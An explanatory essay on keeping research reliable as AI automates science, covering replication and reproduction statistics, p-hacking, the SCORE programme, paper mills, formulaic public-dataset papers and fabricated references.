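# Keeping research reliable as AI systems automate large parts of science

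## What makes a research finding unreliable, and how often do published findings fail?

A research finding is reliable to the extent that other people can rerun the analysis and get the same numbers, or collect new data and see the same effect. A large share of published findings fail these checks. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have studied the reasons for decades, and much of the failure can be explained without fraud, by small samples, flexible analysis and a preference for positive results. AI systems now do a growing part of research. They clean data, choose statistical models, run experiments and write papers faster than people can check the results. Automation could add false findings to science or remove them, depending a good deal on how it affects these existing weaknesses.

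An AI research agent is a language model with tools that carries out research steps on its own, from data analysis to a whole study. A chatbot can explain a regression, but an agent can also open the data file, write and run the code, and decide from the output what to try next. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky (2026) gives the example of asking Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, how education relates to political participation in a dataset. Claude Code will load and clean the data, run the regressions, draw the figures and save publication-ready tables. If the user doesn't name a statistical model, it guesses, and Pepinsky thinks it usually guesses correctly. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes instructions ranging from a fully described research design to "find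 me something interesting".

Nobody has a precise count of how many researchers work this way. The most useful figure comes from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), for which Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of those surveyed, 81% had tried generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% for economists, 25% for political scientists and 4% for education researchers. The sample was not representative, and the invitation offered access to paid Claude accounts, which probably attracted people already curious about the tools. On the other hand, the question left out anyone who used agents only through a desktop app, and use may have grown since the survey. Agent users also reported posting about 75% more working papers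 over six months than colleagues in the same discipline and career stage, but they did not report more journal submissions. Early adopters may have been more productive to begin with.

AI companies have since published broader figures. For the Google study *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to verify output. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. At OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists for *Science at the Frontier*. They found that the scientists followed up on the AI's output, for instance to have it checked or revised, after about a third of their requests. The scientists may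 have checked some of the remaining output elsewhere.

### The basic terms

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether coffee improves memory. She gives coffee to 50 volunteers and decaf to 50 others, then asks everyone to recall a list of words. The coffee group remembers slightly more words. Coffee may have improved their memory, or people with better memories may have landed in that group by chance.

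The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. If her p-value is 0.03 and coffee does nothing, about three trials in a hundred would still show a gap at least this large. Researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value falls below a threshold called alpha, which most fields set at 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that coffee does nothing, although people very often read it that way. The actual chance can be very far from 3%.

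A false positive is a result reported as a real effect when there is none. For example, coffee might do nothing for memory, but a psychologist gets p = 0.03 by luck and reports a benefit. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. If coffee does help and her trial has 80% power, it has a one in five chance of missing the effect. Power grows with the size of the sample and the size of the effect, so small studies of subtle effects have low power.

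Replication means testing a published claim again with new or independent data, as when a second laboratory recruits 200 new volunteers and repeats the coffee trial. Reproduction means rerunning the original analysis on the original data to see whether it gives the same numbers, as when a colleague runs the psychologist's code on her spreadsheet and checks whether the result is still 0.03. Reproduction will catch a typing error but not a lucky sample, because it uses the same sample.

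A specification is one complete set of analysis choices (data, variables, exclusions, model) for a given question, and p-hacking means trying several specifications and reporting one because its p-value is low. The psychologist finds no effect for words, tries faces and then digits, excludes the volunteers who slept badly, and reports the result for digits at p = 0.04. Hypothesising after the results are known (HARKing) means presenting a pattern found in the data as if it had been predicted. She notices that coffee helped only the volunteers over 40, then writes an introduction explaining why theory predicts this. Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published while null results are not. For example, twenty laboratories run the coffee trial, one gets p < 0.05, and only that result appears in a journal. Selective reporting is a wider term for choosing what to report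 by looking at the results, with or without intent to mislead.

### From p-values to the share of findings that are true

An alpha of 5% does not mean that about 5% of published positive findings are false. That share also depends on the studies' statistical power and on the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true, which cannot be determined from a single study.

Imagine a field that tests N hypotheses. Call the share of them that are true the prior. There are then N × prior true hypotheses, and the studies detect a fraction of these equal to the power, which gives N × prior × power true positives. The other N × (1 − prior) hypotheses are false, and a fraction alpha of them comes out significant anyway. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of positive findings that are true: the true positives divided by all positives. N cancels, which leaves

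PPV = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × alpha)

Doctors use the same reasoning for diagnostic tests, and *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces the model back to that use. Even a good test for a rare disease produces many false alarms, because most of the people tested don't have the disease.

Take 1,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, with 80% power and an alpha of 5%.

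| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No effect | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 80/125, or 64%. More than a third of the positive findings are false, even though the researchers in this imaginary field ran one test per hypothesis, with good power, and reported every result.

If power drops to 20%, the 45 false positives stay and only 20 true ones remain, so the PPV falls to 31%. *The N-Pact Factor*, an evaluation of journals by sample size and power, says researchers often wrongly assume that power stops mattering once a study has found a significant result. The prior has an even larger effect. If only 1% of the hypotheses are true, the PPV is 14% at the original power.

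The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005). Ioannidis writes the prior as R, the ratio of true to false relationships among those a field tests, and shows that a finding is more likely true than false when power × R exceeds alpha. At 80% power and an alpha of 5%, that requires more than one true hypothesis for every sixteen false ones. Some fields fall far short of that ratio. In his example, geneticists with 60% power test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and only ten have one. A variant with a p-value just below 0.05 then has only about a 0.12% chance of being truly linked to schizophrenia, up from 0.01% before the study.

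Ioannidis adds a term for bias, u, which is the share of otherwise negative results that researchers report as positive because of how they designed, analysed or presented the study. In the base case above, a u of 10% turns 2 of the 20 missed effects into true positives and about 85 of the 855 correct negatives into false positives, so the PPV drops from 64% to 39%. He also considers what happens when many teams test the same question and readers notice only the positive results. With ten independent teams, each false hypothesis has a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the base-case PPV falls to about 22% even without bias.

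His title is a stronger claim than his formula supports. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but they call the proof partly circular. They argue that the model weakens the evidence from any study, even a meta-analysis, so much that it is bound to produce low probabilities of truth. Part of the problem is that the formula treats a p-value of 0.049 the same as one of 0.0001. Sorting hypotheses into true and false is also somewhat artificial, because real effects come in all sizes, including very small ones. Despite these objections, the formula correctly identifies what makes findings more or less trustworthy. But it can't be used to calculate what share of the literature is false, because nobody has measured the prior for most fields.

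By the same arithmetic, a successful replication makes a positive finding much more likely to be true. Suppose other laboratories try to replicate all 125 positive findings in the base case, again with 80% power. About 64 of the 80 true findings will replicate, but only about 2 of the 45 false ones, so a finding that has passed twice is true about 97% of the time. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make this point in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They also note that of 166 reported links between genes and common diseases that scientists had studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently.

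### How a few flexible choices multiply false positives

All of this assumes that alpha is the actual error rate for each hypothesis, 5%. That holds only if the researcher fixes the test before seeing the data. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated what happens when the researcher doesn't. They generated 15,000 random samples with no effect in them, typically two groups of 20 observations, and analysed each sample in several ways, as a researcher with a few options might. They counted a false positive if any of the analyses gave p < 0.05.

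| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| (A) Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| (B) Whether to add 10 observations per group when the first test fails | 7.7% |
| (C) Whether to control for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| (D) Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
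| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| A, B, C and D | 60.7% |

Analysis options that each look harmless combine into dozens of specifications, and each specification is another chance of a false positive. If k tests were fully independent and each had a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which reaches 64% at twenty tests. Tests on the same data overlap, so the chance still rises with more tests, but more slowly.

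Many researchers think it does almost no harm to test the data as they collect it and stop when the result is significant. Around 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to doing this in a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite. In Simmons and colleagues' simulations, a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests again after adding each new observation per group, and stops at 50 per group even without a significant result gets a false positive 22% of the time.

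Simmons and colleagues also showed this with real participants and real data, "proving" that listening to the Beatles makes people younger. They first reported that 20 undergraduates listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece and then gave their birth dates. Controlling for father's age, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). Every statement in that account is accurate, but it leaves out that there were 34 students and a third song, that the experimenters ran the analysis after every ten or so participants, and that they also asked about mother's age, political orientation, the square root of 100 and several other things, any of which they could have used in the analysis. Without controlling for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

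Simmons and colleagues did this on purpose, but they are clear that researchers ordinarily do it in good faith. When several ways of handling outliers are defensible, people tend to settle on the one that gives a publishable answer and sincerely believe it was the right one. Among about 30 articles on reaction times, those that used a fixed cut-off for "too slow" responses set it anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and any of these limits could be defended. The problem arises whenever the choice among analyses depends on their results, whatever the researcher's motive. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the same is true of coding agents. When an agent revises its analysis after inspecting the data, the choice of test depends on the data, and the p-value loses its guarantee whether or not the agent was looking for a favourable result.

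If the false-positive rate in the base case above were 60.7%, the 900 false hypotheses would yield about 546 positives, and the PPV could not exceed about 15% even if the studies caught all 100 true effects. This is a worst case, since it assumes that every researcher uses all four freedoms. The psychology blog Replication Index, in *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), recounts how the 2011 article shook the field by suggesting that most published results in psychology could be false positives. The simulations alone cannot show this, because they give the error rate only for someone who uses all four freedoms on an effect that does not exist. They don't measure how many researchers do so or how many of the effects under study are real. *False-Positive Citations* (2018), a later paper by the same three researchers, puts special weight on preregistration, which means fixing and publishing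 the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data.

### How often published findings fail

The largest attempt so far to check how much of the literature holds up is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in 2019 with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. Its 865 researchers drew on 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. Three papers in *Nature* in April 2026 gave the main results, one each for replication, reproduction and robustness, which means trying other reasonable analyses on the same data. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated much of the work, summarised them in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

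*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The researchers sampled papers at random, but could replicate only those for which they had the money, equipment and volunteers. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started on 198 and finished 164. The replications were careful by the standards of the field. Teams used the original materials where they could, registered their plans and had them peer reviewed beforehand, and used samples large enough to give a median power of 99.6% to detect the originally reported effect.

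By the usual criterion, a significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated (a paper with several claims counted fractionally). Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect in the opposing pattern. If the failures were all cases of no effect, chance should produce a significant opposite result only about 2.5% of the time, so some of these studies probably picked up a real effect that differed between the original and replication settings. Counting claims instead of papers gives a replication rate of 55.1%. Rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and the differences between disciplines were within what chance would produce.

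The effects also shrank. Tyner and colleagues expressed them as correlations (r), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of r gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so that share fell from roughly 6% to 1%.

Some shrinkage was inevitable, because SCORE replicated only positive results. The median original study had 206 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every study of that size with a significant result has overestimated it by more than a third, and a larger or more representative sample will bring the estimate back down. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. How much it matters depends on how strictly the literature filters for significance, which appears to be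 very strictly. Tyner and colleagues collected all the outcomes, significant or not, in a subsample of 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% of 3,066 claims were significant. In the base case above, the figure would be 12.5%. Even a field that tested only true hypotheses at 80% power would get 80%. Unless social scientists test almost only true hypotheses and have very high power, many null results never make it into the papers.

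The 49.3% also depends on how one defines success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and replication data and testing whether the combined effect is significant. This measure is generous because the pooled data include the original result, which was already known to be positive. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original estimate falls within the replication's margin of error, a test that a paper can fail because the replication found a larger effect than the paper reported. The median of the 13 rates is also 49.3%, so "about half" is a fair summary, though the range is wide.

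Many published results do not reproduce exactly, even though reproduction involves no new data and no new choices. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Miske, Abatayo and colleagues took a random sample of 600 papers and first looked for the data. They found available data for only 144 papers (24%) and could rebuild the dataset from source data for another 38. Of the 143 papers they assessed, 53.6% reproduced precisely, meaning that all the statistics came out the same, and 73.5% reproduced at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effects or within 0.05 of the original p-values.

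Much of the failure comes from missing data and code. When authors had shared both, 91% of papers reproduced approximately and 77% precisely, according to the Center for Open Science. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the rates were 38% and 11%. If a rebuilt dataset gives a different answer, the original may be wrong, or the analysts may have handled an undocumented step differently. But even with shared data and code, analysts could not reproduce the exact numbers in nearly a quarter of papers, and for about 70% of the original 600 they had nothing to run. Miske and colleagues found higher reproduction rates in political science and economics, and in journals that require authors to share their data.

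The robustness results bear most directly on p-hacking, because they show how much a result can vary with the analyst's choices. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave it, with the original data, to at least five analysts, who were asked to test it however they thought best and report a single main result. Of the 504 reanalyses, only 34% came within 0.05 of the original effect size in Cohen's d, which measures the gap between groups in standard deviations, and 57% fell within a band four times as wide. Overall conclusions agreed more often, with 74% matching the original, 24% finding no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% finding the opposite.

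Roughly one competent analysis in four does not support a typical claim. All the analysts upheld the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies. In the other 66, someone who wanted a different answer could have got one without doing anything a reviewer would object to. Analysts who rated themselves more expert did not agree with the original findings any more often, which is evidence that the disagreement was not just due to incompetence. Experiments held up better than observational studies, which require more decisions about the analysis. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not get and studies they had failed to reproduce, so the literature as a whole may well be less robust than these results suggest. The analysts had also seen the original papers, which may have biased them towards the published analysis, although some may instead have looked for an alternative.

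Across the SCORE programme, measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related, so a paper whose numbers reproduce perfectly may still fail when tested on new data. SCORE also tested how well people and algorithms could predict which claims would replicate, and the people did better.

### Why a failed replication does not prove the original false

Tyner and colleagues warn against concluding from the replication results that half of social science is false, partly because a replication can miss a real effect. The reported power of 99.6% is the power to detect the effect as originally reported, and the original reports were probably too high. The median replication had 545 participants. If the true correlation behind a claim were 0.10, the median that the replications found, a simple test with that many participants would have a power of about 65%, so it would miss the effect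 about one time in three.

The failure rate alone is a poor guide to how many claims are true, because replications can miss true effects. Assume that a false claim "replicates" by luck 2.5% of the time. If the replications detected every true effect, a success rate of 49.3% would imply that about 48% of the claims were true. If they detected only 65% of true effects (65% power), the same success rate would imply about 75%. The true share could lie outside this range, because the calculation treats every claim alike.

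The two studies may also differ in an important way that nobody noticed. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of political behaviour in the United States that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of whatever country the participants live in. Which of these counts as the same experiment depends on what one thinks caused the original effect, and the two sides often disagree about that. Replicators also make mistakes in running their studies.

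A failed replication is evidence against a claim, and sometimes strong evidence, depending on its statistical power to detect a realistic effect and how closely its design matched the original study's. Several independent failures count for much more than one. Successful replications also call for caution, because two studies can share a confounding factor or a faulty measure. In that case, the result will keep replicating as long as researchers use the same design, even though the explanation for it is wrong.

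## What do paper mills show about science when papers become cheap to produce?

A paper mill is a business that mass-produces low-quality or fabricated papers and sells authorship of them, mostly to people whose jobs or promotions depend on publishing. Unlike most researchers whose findings fail to replicate, it isn't trying to discover anything. Its customers need a publication for their CVs, and a false result serves that purpose as well as a true one. Mills were producing papers cheaply years before language models could write one, so their history gives some idea of what happens to a scientific literature when papers become much cheaper to produce.

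### How a paper mill works

A paper mill starts with a template. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes premade sentences in which only the technical terms vary, so a paper about one gene in liver cancer can become a paper about another gene in stomach cancer. For data, mills invent experiments, retouch figures or reuse figures from earlier papers. They can also download a public dataset, which is safer for them because the numbers are real.

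Next, the mill sells the places on the author list. Anna Abalkina's study of a Russia-based mill, *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), describes businesses that pose as editing or translation services but charge far more than real ones. These businesses will also find co-authors, submit the manuscript and handle the revisions. The Russia-based mill had customers at more than 300 universities in at least 39 countries.

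*BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) is the best source on prices. It covers 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses on Telegram and the web. The median price was $788 for first author, $676 for second and $420 for fifth, and first authorships ranged from $57 to $5,631. The sample is not systematic, because Richardson and colleagues chose businesses whose advertisements were easy to collect. At the median prices, selling all five authorships on a paper would bring in about $3,000. *BuyTheBy* cites a mill that offered a journal editor about $3,000 for every paper accepted, so that mill was presumably charging more.

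Paper mills have reason to pay compliant editors, because peer review is the one step a mill can't do itself. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal that names the editor who handled each article. They flagged 45 editors. Most had accepted papers that the journal later retracted, or that readers criticised on the website PubPeer, significantly more often than chance would explain. The others had sent their own submissions unusually often to flagged editors. The 45 made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Some of that concentration follows from how Richardson and colleagues picked the editors, but it is still very large. More than half of the 45 had also written articles that PLOS ONE retracted, and the members of one group sent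 most of their submissions to one another. They may have been working with a mill, or just doing each other favours.

Other businesses guarantee publication. One called ARDA listed 14 journals on its website in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. When the index Scopus dropped a group of these journals, ARDA removed them from its list and added new ones. Richardson and colleagues examined five of ARDA's journals and found that between 34% and 98.7% of the articles in each had nothing to do with the journal's subject. A journal on HIV/AIDS care, for example, had published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

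Finally, mills cite their own papers, possibly as an extra service for customers who pay for citations. These citations make it look as though other researchers have read the papers.

### How fast mill papers are multiplying

Richardson and colleagues combined experts' lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected mill papers. The number published each year has been doubling about every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole doubles every 15 years. Retractions double only every 3.3 years, and journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers that Richardson and colleagues could match to a publication database.

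Part of this growth may come from people looking harder for fraud. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale fraud could always have existed and only recently come to light. They also cite an expert consensus that most mill papers remain undetected, so the total number is also uncertain.

In a network of 2,213 papers that shared duplicated images, papers in the same cluster tended to come out at around the same time and with the same publishers, as one would expect if someone had made them in batches. In six areas of RNA biology, journals corrected 1.5% to 2.5% of papers, but retraction rates varied much more. They peaked at around 4% for papers on long non-coding RNAs, a favourite subject of mills, but were only about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9. Honest mistakes would probably not produce such a gap.

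To estimate how common mill papers are in cancer research, Scancar and colleagues trained a text classifier on titles and abstracts. They used 2,202 retracted papers that the Retraction Watch database attributes to mills, plus the same number of presumably genuine papers. On papers held back from training, the classifier caught 87% of the mill papers and correctly passed 96% of the genuine ones. On a second set, which included 3,094 papers that image experts suspected of coming from mills, those rates were 87% and 99%. They then ran the classifier on 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%.

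The share of cancer papers that come from mills may differ from the 9.87% that were flagged, because some flags are false alarms. Scancar and colleagues calculate that about 30% of flags would be false if 10% of papers came from mills. That calculation assumes a specificity of 96%, meaning that 4% of genuine papers are wrongly flagged. Together, those figures would have produced flags on about 12% of papers, more than they found. With the same specificity, the 9.87% implies that about 7% of cancer papers come from mills and about four in ten flags are false. If the specificity is 99%, about 10% come from mills and fewer than one in ten flags are false.

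Even these estimates may be too high, because the genuine papers used for comparison were not typical. They came from *Cell* and three other prestigious journals, from Nordic institutions and, in the training set, from highly cited Taiwanese research. An honest but routine paper from a Chinese hospital probably looks more like a mill paper than papers in *Cell* do, and the classifier flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers compared with 2% of American ones. Scancar and colleagues are partly reassured that the classifier produced few false positives and that most of the mill papers it missed were Chinese. But their test included too few genuine Chinese papers to reveal much bias against such papers.

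On the other hand, the classifier flagged only around 1% of papers from the early 2000s, before anyone had reported a paper mill. This suggests that it raises few false alarms, unless older papers are written differently. The flagged share had passed 15% by the early 2020s. Among papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it passed 10% in 2022.

### The NHANES papers

A mill that invents its data can get caught, for instance when a reader spots the same image in two papers. Using public data from real people removes that risk. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, or NHANES, interviews and examines around 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle, and the US government puts the results online. A recent release has more than 700 variables. Free software packages download the data and help with the analysis, so an author who wants to link a variable to a disease has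 to do little more than choose the two. Even if none of the variables were related, more than 12,000 of the roughly 245,000 pairs that 700 variables form would come out significant at p < 0.05.

*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 papers of this kind, which link a single factor to a health condition. They appeared in 147 journals, at an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. One research group sent two papers on the same body-shape index to two journals at the same time, one linking it to calcium deposits in the aorta and the other to cognitive impairment, and both journals accepted. The search was narrow. A simple PubMed search for NHANES finds far more papers, 4,926 in 2023 and 7,876 in 2024, though many of these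 will be good research.

Many authors used only part of the NHANES data. Suchak and colleagues examined 14 papers on a blood measure called the systemic immune-inflammation index and found that 10 left out survey years with data on the condition studied. Two papers linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although diabetes data were available from 1999 to 2020. The ten surveys from 1999 to 2018 alone allow 55 unbroken periods, so researchers could p-hack by trying many periods and reporting only one that gave a significant result. Readers can't tell from the published papers whether this happened. The unused years would also have made a good replication sample, because NHANES recruits new participants for every survey.

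Rerunning the analyses would not expose the problem. The data are public and the methods are standard, so many of these papers would probably reproduce exactly. The problem appears only when someone looks at the papers together, and Suchak and colleagues accept that each paper's data and statistics may be sound in isolation.

### Correcting 28 tests at once

Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers, 24 of them from 2023 or 2024. Each reported a significant association between depression and some factor. None corrected for multiple testing, and an author who ran a single test would have had no reason to. But one team testing all 28 factors would have needed a correction, so Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one family of tests.

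They used a method called Benjamini–Yekutieli, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It works as follows:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply each p-value by the number of tests, here 28, and divide by its rank.
3. Multiply again by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, which is about 3.93. This makes the method valid however the tests depend on one another, which matters when they all use the same survey.
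4. If a result ends up with a higher corrected value than one ranked below it, lower it to match.
5. Keep the results with a corrected value under 0.05.

For example, the link with inflammatory bowel disease has p = 0.002 and ranks 13th, so its corrected p-value is 0.002 × 28 × 3.93 / 13 = 0.017, and it remains significant. The link with muscle mass has p = 0.008 and is tied with another result for ranks 14 and 15. Its corrected p-value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15 = 0.059, so it is no longer significant.

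| Factor linked to depression | Published p-value | Corrected value | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary vitamin C | <0.001 | <0.001 | Yes |
| Physical activity (2022 paper) | <0.001 | <0.001 | Yes |
| Triglyceride-glucose index | <0.001 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.002 | 0.017 | Yes |
| Muscle mass | 0.008 | 0.059 | No |
| Dietary anthocyanidins (plant pigments) | 0.020 | 0.133 | No |
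| Physical activity (2024 paper) | 0.032 | 0.153 | No |
| Mediterranean diet | 0.039 | 0.161 | No |
| Blood pressure | 0.044 | 0.173 | No |

Of the 28 associations, 13 survived and 15 did not.

The result depends heavily on the correction method. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves out the factor of 3.93, and all 28 associations would remain significant under it, because the highest p-value is 0.044 and 0.044 × 28 / 28 is still below 0.05. Any list of only significant results would also remain significant, because the correction is meant for a list of all the tests, including the nonsignificant ones. The 28 papers include only tests that someone published, and Suchak and colleagues considered it impossible to determine how many hypotheses researchers could have tested.

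Across all 341 papers, authors linked 169 different factors to at least one condition. As a rough check, suppose that researchers had tested all 169 for a link to depression and published only the 28 significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction would then leave the same 13 significant, as it would for any number of tests between about 95 and 325. The figure of 13 is therefore more robust than the original calculation suggests, provided that many non-significant tests went unpublished.

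The 15 associations that dropped out could still be true. Physical activity appears in both groups because one paper on it had a much lower p-value than the other. Surviving the correction makes chance an unlikely explanation for an association, but it doesn't make the association useful. NHANES examines each person only once, so a link between diet and depression could mean that poor diet contributes to depression, that depressed people eat badly, or that poverty leads to both. Suchak and colleagues also criticise the papers for this. Depression has many interacting causes, and analysing one factor at a time can't separate them.

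### From one survey to 36 datasets

*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 36 health and biomedical datasets. The team used each dataset's publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the next three years, and picked out the datasets whose 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% confidence interval. They then checked whether the titles of papers using those datasets had become more formulaic and whether the mix of authors' countries had changed.

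Nine datasets stood out, together accounting for 23,005 papers in 2025, up from 7,655 in 2022. The 2025 total was 11,577 higher than the earlier trend predicted, an excess of about half. As a control, Spick and colleagues counted papers that mention genomics, a field that once produced many unreliable findings and responded with much stricter standards. The number of those papers grew only 1.4-fold.

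| Data source | Growth in papers, 2022 to 2025 | A title word that spread, and its share of titles |
|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER (US public health statistics) | 17.4-fold | "trends", 20% to 69% |
| TriNetX (patient records) | 8.0-fold | "cohort", 11% to 24% |
| FAERS (reports of drug side effects) | 5.6-fold | "safety", 7% to 20% |
| NHANES | 2.4-fold | "association", 26% to 41% |
| UK Biobank | 2.3-fold | "risk", 29% to 33% |
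| Genomics (control) | 1.4-fold | no word rose or fell by more than 2.5 points |

The case is weaker for some of the nine datasets than for others. The titles of UK Biobank papers barely changed, and UK Biobank released new data over the period, which gives honest researchers a good reason to write more papers. Growth in CDC WONDER papers is much harder to explain that way, especially as most of them used the same software and workflow. China's share of papers on the nine datasets rose from 27% to 45%, but the growth in TriNetX papers came mainly from the United States, where many of the authors work at medical schools and write for conferences.

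The side-effect papers may be the most dangerous. FAERS collects voluntary reports, so it can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. A careless paper could frighten patients off a medicine they need or reassure them about a harmful one.

### Invented references

A reference to a nonexistent paper is a clearer warning sign than a formulaic title, since nobody can have read the cited paper. For a letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University used an AI-assisted system to check the references of 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), they found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were invented. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the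 affected papers.

The share of papers with fabricated references has risen about tenfold. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024. The audit could not determine the cause, though language models are the obvious candidate because they are known for making up plausible references. Practical Neurology lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and uncritical use of AI among the causes that Topaz and colleagues considered. It also notes that they estimated how many of the flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes they missed, so the true rate could be higher. An invented reference proves that the authors did not check their bibliography. The paper's analysis may still be correct,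 but readers have less reason to trust it.

### How much of this is due to AI?

The evidence that AI caused the surge in open-data papers is circumstantial. It rests mainly on timing and formulaic titles, and the timing does not fit perfectly. NHANES papers first jumped in 2022, from about 4 a year to 33, but ChatGPT was not available until the end of November that year. Software packages and pressure to publish can explain that jump without a chatbot. Similarly, Richardson and colleagues projected their growth curve forward from 2020, so mill papers were already doubling every 1.5 years before authors had tools like ChatGPT.

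AI is a more plausible explanation for what came next, because it removes most of the remaining work, which is writing the paper. But the number of papers on each dataset rose sharply in different years, from 2023 to 2025, so the release of one tool can't explain the whole increase. Spick and colleagues suggest that people discovered the datasets at different times. They also say it is hard to tell from outside whether a mill produced the papers or many individuals wrote them separately with language models. An honest newcomer with a simple question may also write a paper that looks just like these.

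The reliability of the literature depends fairly little on which tool made papers easier to produce. A researcher who has to spend a year on each hypothesis has a strong reason to pick a plausible one. If a test takes an afternoon, even a very unlikely hypothesis is worth trying, and as the share of tested hypotheses that are true falls, so does the share of positive findings that are true (the PPV). Checking has not become easier in the same way. Singer (2025) observes in *Confronting the inevitable*, a letter responding to Richardson and colleagues, that the marginal cost of fraud is approaching zero while peer review remains expensive.

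### What publishers have done, and who bears the cost

In September 2025 two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, tightened their rules for papers based on public health databases (Institut Pasteur, *Les éditeurs sévissent face aux réutilisations inappropriées de bases de données publiques*, 2025). PLOS journals now check the research question and the age of the dataset, to stop data dredging and "salami slicing" (dividing one study into several papers). According to *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026), the two publishers no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone. Authors must add either experiments that show the result is robust or data from their own institution.

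The editor-in-chief of PLOS ONE has said that the rejection rate for such papers rose from 40% to 94%. Unless nearly all the submissions are worthless, the journal must be rejecting some sound ones. The demand for extra data is also hardest on researchers who use public datasets because they can't afford to collect their own. *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets*, a 2025 *PLOS Medicine* editorial by Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, lists wider access to research among the main benefits of open data. Ide and Nakayama worry that journals will shut out early exploratory work and mistake inexperience for bad intent.

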